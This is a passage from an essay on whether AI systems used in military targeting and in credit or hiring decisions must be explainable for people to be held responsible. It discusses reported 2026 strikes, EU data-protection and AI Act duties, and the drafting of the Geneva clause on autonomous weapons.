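Even if using a weapon is unlawful, the person who fires it may not be to blame. A state can break the law through many people's failures, and a captain may have had no reason to doubt superiors who assured her that the weapon had passed its review. Kwik and Van Engers are more worried that guilty people will escape blame because a weapon is opaque. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused knew the crime "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and someone who does not understand a weapon can deny knowing what it would do.

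In a finance case, an American appeals court found that Michael Coscia had intended to manipulate markets with a trading program, largely because of testimony that he had asked for it to work that way. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit and it had discovered the same tactic, his intent would have been much harder to prove. A commander who tells a weapon to stop a convoy, without specifying how, might have a similar defence.

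Moral blame need not follow the criminal law here. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded city, knowing that nobody can predict what it will do there, is to blame for the civilians it kills, just as a drunk driver is to blame for the pedestrian he hits. Not knowing what the weapon would do excuses a commander only if she had good reason to think it was predictable.

### One flagged truck

Suppose that 5 per cent of the trucks in an area are military, and a system flags 90 per cent of military trucks and 10 per cent of civilian ones, the same rates as in the brain scan example. Out of 1,000 trucks, the system flags 45 military ones and 95 civilian ones, so a flagged truck has only about a 32 per cent chance of being military.

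A commander who attacks a truck just because the system flagged it will probably hit civilians, and she can know this without an explanation of why it was flagged. The Protocol says that an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. If her superiors told her only that the system catches 90 per cent of military trucks, she might think a flagged truck was almost certainly military. That would give her some excuse, but it would not excuse the people who left out the other figures.

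The commander also needs to know what share of the trucks in the area are military. The same system's flags are right 90 per cent of the time where half the trucks are military, but only about 8 per cent of the time where 1 per cent are. The explanation for a flag might be identical in both areas.

An explanation could still help her separate good flags from bad ones. Suppose the system gives one main reason for each flag, and testers have counted how often each reason goes with a military truck:

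| Reason given | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Probability that the truck is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a known arms depot | 27 | 5 | 84% |
| Unusually heavy load | 9 | 33 | 21% |
| Driving at night without lights | 9 | 57 | 14% |

If the reason is the arms depot, she can be much more confident than with a flag alone, though about one such truck in six is still civilian. For the other 108 of the 140 flagged trucks, the reason should make her less confident. She could not work this out from the reasons alone. Driving without lights sounds suspicious, but civilians in a war zone may also want to avoid being seen from the air. The explanation adds a lot to the figure of 32 per cent only if it is faithful and she knows how strong each reason is as evidence.

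A second look could help the commander as much. Suppose a drone crew recognises 80 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones, and its errors are independent of the system's. If the crew also identifies a flagged truck as military, the probability that it is military rises to about 88 per cent (36/40.75). The crew does not need to know why the system flagged the truck, and may do better without knowing, because people who have read that a truck left an arms depot may see what they expect to see.

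These percentages do not determine whether she may attack. In recommendations to governments on military AI, Human Rights Watch (2026) warns against substituting probabilities for the qualitative judgements that the law requires. A truck that is almost certainly military may be parked outside a hospital or carrying prisoners, and the commander has to consider this even if the system does not account for it.

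### Why soldiers may need training more than explanations

Wood argues that explanations are less useful in war than many official principles suggest. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in gun system fires at objects whose speed and heading suggest a threat. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and soldiers can use them responsibly if they know when the weapons work and when they don't.

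Where a weapon does contain AI, Wood says, the AI is often simple enough to understand. Some opaque systems also do jobs in which they are unlikely to attack the wrong target, such as flying a fighter jet in close combat with another jet. This probably described military AI better in 2024 than it does now. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, works with American targeting software to identify points of interest.

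Wood thinks the value of explaining an opaque system depends on who receives the explanation. When humans are off the loop, nobody can read one during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover everything the weapon might meet, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. When humans are in or on the loop, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. Designers have more time and can use explanations to correct the system before anyone deploys it. Engineers can also use them to find the cause of a mistake afterward.

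Soldiers mainly need to predict what the system will do, and Wood thinks they learn to do this by training with it. Wood compares opaque systems to combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and will usually predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who has never met it. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because he knows there is. Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food, but telling a stranger this would not help much, because the stranger does not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

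Wood also warns that explanations may make shallow training look sufficient. Commanders may assume that anyone with general training can use an explainable system, or that soldiers who have learned one system can easily switch to another. Explainability could then become a "check box" that allows an army to deploy a weapon whose behavior nobody can reliably predict.

Wood uses the USS *Vincennes* as an example of poor teamwork between people and machines. In 1988, the American cruiser's crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. On this account, the crew did not need a better explanation of how Aegis worked.

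The comparison with dogs has limits. A software update can make months of experience out of date overnight. Handlers learn from mistakes they can see, but a crew that attacks trucks from the air may never find out that one of them was carrying vegetables. The crew could become very familiar with the system and very confident in it without learning when it is wrong. They would need error rates from testers, and explanations might sometimes reveal mistakes that their experience would not.

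### Setting limits before the launch

Training helps a commander decide when to use an autonomous weapon, but critics doubt that she controls what it does afterwards. Many of them demand "meaningful human control", for which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. The two philosophers concluded that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything morally important around them.

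Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat will keep an office at 72°F even if a visitor with a medical condition needs it to be warmer. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason, but the person who set it still controls it and is at fault for not thinking of the visitor. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, though not where the bullets land. This limited control does not show that the shooter is using the gun well, but it seems to be enough to make the shooter responsible.

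Wood concludes that a commander can control an unsupervised weapon by setting limits before she launches it. The hardware imposes some limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. She can add others by choosing where and when the weapon operates and what it counts as a target. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The commander could keep it away from building sites and farms, use it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles, or require a camera to confirm each target.

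Wood argues that if a commander sends the weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, it is carrying out her will. If it hits a bulldozer instead, she remains responsible because she knew that this could happen. Wood compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may also be inside.

This is a good reply to Sparrow's worry that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. To set sensible limits, the commander has to know what the weapon can mistake for a tank, but she does not need to know why it attacks each vehicle. The argument also supports Wood's reply to Taylor. However, holding the commander responsible for everything that follows from the launch goes too far if that includes the effects of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed.

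Limits also become less effective the longer the weapon operates. Suppose civilian bulldozers enter the grid square at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that one arrives is about 0.2 per cent during the minute a shell is in the air, but nearly 10 per cent during an hour-long search. A tank crew might also surrender during that hour, and a weapon that detects engine noise cannot recognise raised hands. If the commander knows this, she can shorten the search or choose another weapon. If she does neither, she is responsible for taking the risk, even though she could not foresee which crew would surrender.

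Even if the target-recognition software is opaque, a commander can still rely on simple limits, such as a timer that switches the weapon off regardless of what the software recognizes. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because users could no longer count on what they learned about the weapons in training.

### Systems that recommend targets and plans

Wood thinks systems that only recommend can be more dangerous to human judgement than autonomous weapons, even though a person makes every final decision. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think about the whole attack beforehand, but a commander using a decision-support system often gets the machine's answer first. That answer affects the rest of her thinking, and she may come to trust it more than herself. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading", though good design and training can reduce the problem. The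 distinction isn't always sharp, since a commander who lets software choose the grid square for an autonomous weapon has also handed over part of her judgement.

Kwik and Van Engers deal only with physical weapons, but the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack however the attacker found the target. If a system recommends 50 buildings as targets, someone has to check each one, because general limits cannot replace judgement.

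In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson considers AI recommendations that look bad but may be excellent. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing. The move baffled expert commentators but probably won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects the same from systems that plan military operations. Such a system might calculate that few enemy infantry are near a town and recommend sending in a tank where any officer would send infantry.

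The commander may be unable to see that calculation. Simpson says the commander can then judge the plan only by the system's general reliability, which is mainly for those who tested and approved the system to assess. As long as she follows the instructions for its use, she is not to blame if the plan turns out badly. Responsibility shifts to the people and institutions that authorised the system, though perhaps nobody is to blame if its expected benefits justified the risks. By the same reasoning, she deserves no praise if the plan succeeds.

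Simpson thinks a commander has a duty to follow an AI system's plans, even if nobody can explain them, when her army knows that they achieve its aims at less risk to soldiers and civilians. Simpson rejects a comparison with patients who want to understand their treatment. A patient may accept worse care in return for an explanation because the risk is the patient's own, but a commander who turned down a better plan because nobody could explain it would be risking other people's lives.

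An army probably could not know how reliable an AI system would be in combat. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself under fixed rules. As Simpson acknowledges, military exercises cannot fully reproduce a real enemy, who also adapts. The evidence for a system's reliability may therefore be little more than its record in simulations.

Even an excellent record would not be enough for some attacks. Suppose the system recommends destroying a bridge, and the commander's staff expect ten civilians to die. The commander cannot judge whether ten deaths would be excessive unless she knows what destroying the bridge would achieve, and she cannot work that out from the system's 80 per cent success rate. She needs a reason, for example that the enemy's reserves have to cross the bridge that night. It need not be the reason that influenced the system, provided that her staff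 can check it and it justifies the attack. If a plan puts no civilians at risk, its surprising features matter much less to these duties.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, is less willing to excuse commanders. Filler thinks that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering an attack on the basis of an unverified report. In Filler's view, explainability matters "only instrumentally", because it affects how people can exercise responsibility but not whether they have it. Filler compares the commander to a navy captain who loses her post after a negligent collision while she was asleep. Removing captains in such cases may be a good way to run a navy, but it shows at most that the captain must answer for how she ran the ship, not that she is to blame for the collision.

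Filler's better argument is that nobody may use a system they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances, so a commander who does so is already at fault. But she may have little choice about using it. Simpson imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 targets in five seconds. The operator is in the loop but cannot assess any of the targets, and Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for mistakes. The people who put her in that position should have understood the system.

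### Reported cases from Gaza and Iran

Officers in recent wars may have had too little time to use an explanation even if they had one. Responsible Statecraft cites a +972 Magazine report that approving a target in Israel's war in Gaza took only a few seconds. The report relied on unnamed Israeli officers, and the Israeli military disputed it. Lahmann describes Israel's use of algorithms in Gaza and the West Bank to detect "anomalous behaviour", which may not be hostile. These accounts do not establish which deaths, if any, resulted from software errors. If officers had only a few seconds, they could not have checked why the software had selected a target. They might be to blame for approvals they knew were a formality, but the commanders who set that pace would be more to blame.

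More is known about one strike in Iran, where the United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, American software for intelligence and command. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked at once and could have prepared targets in advance. On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing 123 children according to *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran That Killed 123 Children* (Zhang, 2026).

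AI's role in the strike is still unclear. In March, Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI was involved. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined that possibility, and that Claude does not directly create targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review pointed to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

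Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its findings. It seems likely that AI helped select the site, but no public finding shows that an AI error caused the strike or what the person who approved it knew.

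The reported failures do not seem to have depended on opacity. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against newer images or other data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN the target-development software contained repeated warnings to do this, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If the sources are right, those officials could have realised that something might be wrong by looking at the date of the intelligence and a recent picture of the site, without knowing how Maven worked. Anyone who cut the staff who did such checks, knowing what might follow, may also be indirectly responsible.

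A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on a neighbouring military facility, and found that the building was the intended target. People can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, just as John could press a button without knowing that it started a treadmill. But Zhang reports that the mission considered the site "clearly identifiable" as civilian, and *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the mission found American forces had acted recklessly. If so, not knowing that the building was a school does not excuse them. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding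 Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case that the strikes were war crimes.

Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the strike was not "a blameless mistake". It said the American military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions, even if nobody deliberately targeted a school full of children. This criticism applies whether the mistake began with a person or with software.

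The military also has to find out what went wrong. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that months after the strike, leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind it. By September, Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could prevent some mistakes because it can compare old target files with new images much faster than people, but officers will need to know how often it fails to detect a school.

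Commanders may not have figures on accuracy or harm even for the existing software. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that there is no evidence that Project Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A commander who wants to rely on the system's record instead of an explanation should first ask to see that record.

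## How civilian ethics codes and laws argue for explainability

The law of war requires a commander to gather certain information before she attacks, while civilian codes and laws more often require people to give information to others. They do so partly to help establish who is responsible for a decision, but also to build trust, prevent harm or help someone challenge the result. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

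### Explicability in the ethics codes

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all. They found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of them: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. They added a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

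They argue briefly for joining the two, on the grounds that AI can be just only if others can hold the people and organisations behind it accountable for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why the outcome arose. Their other reasons for wanting intelligibility have little to do with responsibility. People need to understand an AI system to tell whether it is doing good or harm, and to decide sensibly whether to let it act for them.

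We can sometimes know why something happened without knowing who is responsible for it, or the reverse. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the cause was clear but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. With the hiring software, records may show who bought it but not why it ranked April low.

The six documents also used different words. According to Floridi and colleagues, the Asilomar principles called for "transparency", a European ethics group for "accountability" and a House of Lords committee for "intelligibility". Floridi and colleagues think that all six express a need both to understand AI decisions and to hold them to account. That may be true, but putting the two needs under one heading makes it easy to assume that neither can be met without the other.

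Floridi and colleagues recommend that people be able to get a clear, factual explanation of how an important decision was made, especially when something has gone wrong. They leave the details to each industry and do not specify who should give the explanation. They also recommend audits for unfair bias, an AI ombudsperson and compulsory liability insurance for some products. They expect any system of redress to depend on intelligibility, but insurance might need very little, since an insurer can set a premium from accident statistics alone.

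A European Commission expert group adopted explicability as one of four principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group argued that explanations help maintain users' trust and that people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it. It made accountability a separate requirement, covering audits, reports of harm and redress. It also accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced an output, and for those cases it recommended traceability, auditing and openness about what the system can do. Its acceptance of these substitutes suggests that the group did not think accountability always requires an explanation.

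The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also separates explainability from accountability in its AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Developers and operators of AI systems should give the people affected plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, where this is feasible and useful. They should also give anyone harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. A separate principle on accountability calls for records of data, processes and decisions.

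UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closer to making explanation a condition of responsibility. UNESCO's member states agreed that responsibility should always rest with people or existing legal entities, and that liability rules cannot work effectively without transparency. But liability rules can work with quite limited transparency. Strict liability for cars, for example, requires a register of keepers but doesn't require anyone to explain each crash.

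### Data protection law and a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has consented to. In those two cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. People subject to automated decisions can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

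Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

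The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the system was. Sending her the formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. An agency could break the rule if it fitted a simpler model to its scores and described that model, but the simpler model relied on different facts from those used to produce the scores. The Court's suggestion about different data is riskier because the agency could mention a harmless change that would have reversed the result and omit a more troubling one.

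The Austrian court handling the case had worried that CK could not check what the agency told her. Its expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice ruled instead that when information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see. Member states cannot make it a general rule to refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did.

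This arrangement is sensible because CK needs a short account she can understand, while someone checking whether that account is faithful may need the formula and hundreds of other scores.

The Court's main reason for the right was that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It added that access to their data helps people correct mistakes and seek compensation. It did not argue that somebody must be to blame. The duty is a form of answerability. It resembles the moral right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends, but covers only automated decisions.

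The agency had to explain the phone operator's refusal because the Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes this ruling, which came in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Without it, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the operator could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

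If Herbert reads the applications and makes up his own mind, April may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, because no machine alone has rejected her. A company could therefore escape the duty to explain by adding a human decision-maker, although Baum and colleagues think this person is the one who needs an explanation. If Herbert approves every recommendation without reading the files, April could argue that his involvement does not count.

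### Whether an explanation would have changed who was responsible

CK's case also shows how much a duty to explain can do to establish responsibility. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law by not giving her enough information. She then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but it refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

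The 2019 court held the agency responsible for failing to explain, which was clear from what the agency had sent CK. The court did not need to know why her score was low. Nor did anyone have to look inside the software to notice that a very good score did not fit with a refusal.

Responsibility for the refusal itself is a different matter, and the judgment does not settle it. Several things could have happened:

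- The agency might have used the wrong address or confused CK with someone else. The mistake would then be the agency's, or that of whoever supplied the data.
- It might have sent the operator the same good score it sent her, and the operator might have set an absurdly high threshold. The operator would then have to answer for the refusal.
- It might have calculated a second, lower score from accurate data and for good reasons. The refusal might then have been justified, but the agency would have misled CK about it.

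A record could distinguish some of these possibilities without an explanation. If CK had obtained the score the operator received, she would have known whether it matched the one the agency had shown her. The Court likewise treated getting the actual credit profile as a matter of access to her data, and learning why it differed from the score she was shown as a matter of explanation.

An explanation in 2019 could therefore have helped CK find out whom to hold responsible, which supports the weak claim. But it would have come after the refusal, so it could have made people responsible only for later refusals.

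### The AI Act's three duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes stricter rules on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, those that assess whether people are creditworthy. A "provider" develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it. Three articles concern explanation, with these dates for hiring and credit systems:

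| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Provider | Mainly the provider | Deployer |
| What it must provide | Instructions, and a system transparent enough for users to interpret its outputs | A system that a person can understand well enough to supervise, overrule and stop | The system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |
| To whom | Deployer | The person supervising it | The person affected |
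| Main reason | Proper use | Preventing harm to health, safety and rights | Helping people exercise their rights |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect |

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For AI in certain regulated products, they will not apply until August 2028. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard, on quality management. So it is still unclear how much explanation Article 13 will require in practice.

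The position of Article 86 is less clear, because the amendment does not settle whether people can use the right yet. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone, including Article 86, began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, so nobody can use the right before December 2027. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists the relevant uses, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

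Many systems may be exempt from the new duties even after 2027. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the type of system, not just copies already sold. A vendor that starts selling hiring software in 2026 could still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

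When it does apply, Article 86 of the EU AI Act should help April more than the GDPR does. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so Herbert's involvement would not remove her right to an explanation. She could ask his company what part the software had played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the company might reply that the software had advised against her and that Herbert had agreed because she lacked management experience. That would explain Herbert's decision, but it might not explain why the software ranked her low, which is what she would most want to know if she suspected discrimination.

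Article 14 comes closest to the operator claim, since it is meant to ensure that the person supervising a system can interpret its outputs and knows how easily people over-rely on such systems. With that knowledge, Herbert would be better able to notice discrimination. However, the article aims to prevent harm, not to ensure that someone can be blamed for it. The experiment in which biased models misled clinicians is discouraging for that aim, because showing the clinicians what had influenced the models did little to protect them.

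Training might help, but the 2026 amendment weakened the general duty to provide it. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff using AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The postponed rules will require deployers of high-risk systems to choose competent, trained people to supervise those systems. Until then, a company might comply with the Act and still leave Herbert unable to recognise that a college or postcode is standing in for race.

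### From "someone must be accountable" to "the system must be explainable"

In 2022 Baum and colleagues complained that many papers calling for explainable AI, including the one by Floridi and colleagues, do not always show how a need for accountability creates a need for explainability. Most of the codes have the same weakness, though it matters less where they justify explainability by trust or the ability to contest a decision.

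Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, try to supply the missing steps. Drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they argue that moral duties hold between people who could in principle change places. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that she would owe applicants the same if she worked at the bank. A machine cannot change places with her, so a person at the bank has to share reasons with her. If the bank employee can say only that the AI recommended a refusal, Brand and Nannini think he is acting as its instrument rather than as an agent. An explanation would let him adopt or reject the system's reasons.

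This is a good argument for giving the business owner reasons, but, as in Steve's case, they need not be the system's reasons. If an employee follows a system because tests show it is more accurate than he is, he has his own reason for the decision, just as a family doctor does when she follows a specialist's advice. He is a mere instrument only if he has neither independent grounds for the decision nor evidence that the system is reliable.

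Brand and Nannini also observe that policymakers treat explainability as a way of auditing algorithms. If that is the purpose, the explanation should go to the auditor, and the bank could satisfy the auditor without telling Steve anything.

Other rules can achieve much of what people want from accountability. A law can make compensation easier to get by changing who has to prove what. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers software, courts must presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove and the injured person can show that a defect is likely. Someone hurt by a self-driving car might therefore win without learning why it crashed. But the directive covers things like injury and damaged property, so it would not help someone whose only loss was a loan or a job.

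Audits may prevent discrimination better than explanations of individual decisions, but they may require data on sensitive traits, which developers often lack. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows companies to process such data to find and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they keep it secure and delete it afterwards. For most systems the amendment does not require this, so companies that prefer not to know about bias can still avoid checking for it.

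The case for an explanation is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. CK could ask for a human to review her refusal, but unless she knew what the score was based on, she could not tell whether to send the reviewer her payslips, her correct address or proof that she had paid an old debt. The Court of Justice made this argument explicitly, and it applies even if no one is to blame.

Blaming a particular person is harder without some explanation. To decide whether an engineer was careless, investigators usually have to know what went wrong and whether a reasonable test would have revealed it. But the software does not have to explain each output when it produces it. Investigators could later rerun CK's data through the agency's software, changing one fact at a time to see how her score changed. The agency would have to keep the software version and data it had used, and give investigators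 access to both.

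## How weapons policy argues for explainability

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military purposes. Demands that those systems be understandable come instead from armed forces' own policies, the Red Cross and talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. These demands mostly concern what commanders, engineers and investigators can understand, rather than the reasons owed to people a weapon harms.

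### What armed forces and the Red Cross ask for

In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Explainability is not one of the five, but the department's definition of "traceable" covers part of it. Under that definition, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. This requires more than keeping records, because a log might let an investigator reconstruct an attack even if no soldier had understood the weapon beforehand.

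The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's state, and know how to switch its functions on and off. An operator who can see that a weapon is searching the north side of a valley, and can stop it, has what the rule on controls requires, but she may still not know why it ignored one vehicle and attacked the next.

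The AI strategy NATO adopted in 2021 lists "explainability and traceability" as one of its six principles. Under this principle, AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent, which NATO or its members are to achieve through reviews, testing and validation. A separate principle covers responsibility and accountability, and requires clear human responsibility. Like the civilian ethics codes, the strategy includes both principles without showing that one depends on the other.

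"Appropriate" is a sensible qualification, because an engineer needs to understand more than a gunner. But it also leaves each army to decide how much understanding is enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons would strike soldiers and civilians alike. It also recommended banning those that target people, and restricting the targets, duration and area of operation of the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the point, made in its December 2025 position paper, that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. The people at risk include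 wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

The ICRC would limit other targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be taking children to school again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time. This limit also reduces how much a commander has to understand. If she may use the weapon only against warships, she does not need to know how it tells a bus full of soldiers from any other bus.

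### How one clause disappeared twice

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch had the task of agreeing on "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States that wanted a treaty hoped to use the text as a starting point, although the group itself was not negotiating one.

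One clause in it concerned explainability, and it changed repeatedly:

| Version | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Earlier draft | Effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for use |
| 18 December 2025 | Effects that those responsible for use can adequately anticipate and control |
| 7 July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapon operates and functions |
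| 3 September 2026 | Reliability, predictability and traceability |
| Final report | None of the four terms, but use and anticipated effects that "can be understood" |

The earlier draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Unlike many civilian codes, this wording specified who had to be able to understand the weapon. But it referred to the weapon's effects, not its choice of each target. A commander might satisfy it by knowing that a weapon hits bulldozers because its radar cannot distinguish them from tanks, without being able to explain any particular strike.

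GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, left out the clause but kept much of the demand for predictability in other words. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change the parameters of its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the operation. Testing and training should ensure that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do. The draft also included provisions for understandable controls and for investigating incidents that might have broken the law, but none for making a weapon's behaviour traceable or explainable.

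Human Rights Watch asked in January 2026 for the clause to be restored, arguing that all four characteristics are essential to meaningful human control over the use of force. Others agreed, at least in part. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several participants in an online consultation that month wanted the missing language on predictability, traceability and reliability restored.

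The draft of 7 July gave them more than that. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation and functioning of these weapons. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, arguing that, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, it puts into practice the existing legal prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

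### The last week of talks

The group's final session began on 31 August. By 2 September the clause had become 40(c), and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows how differently states understood it. Australia observed that the terms had separate technical meanings. In its view, a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan all wanted a qualifier such as "adequately".

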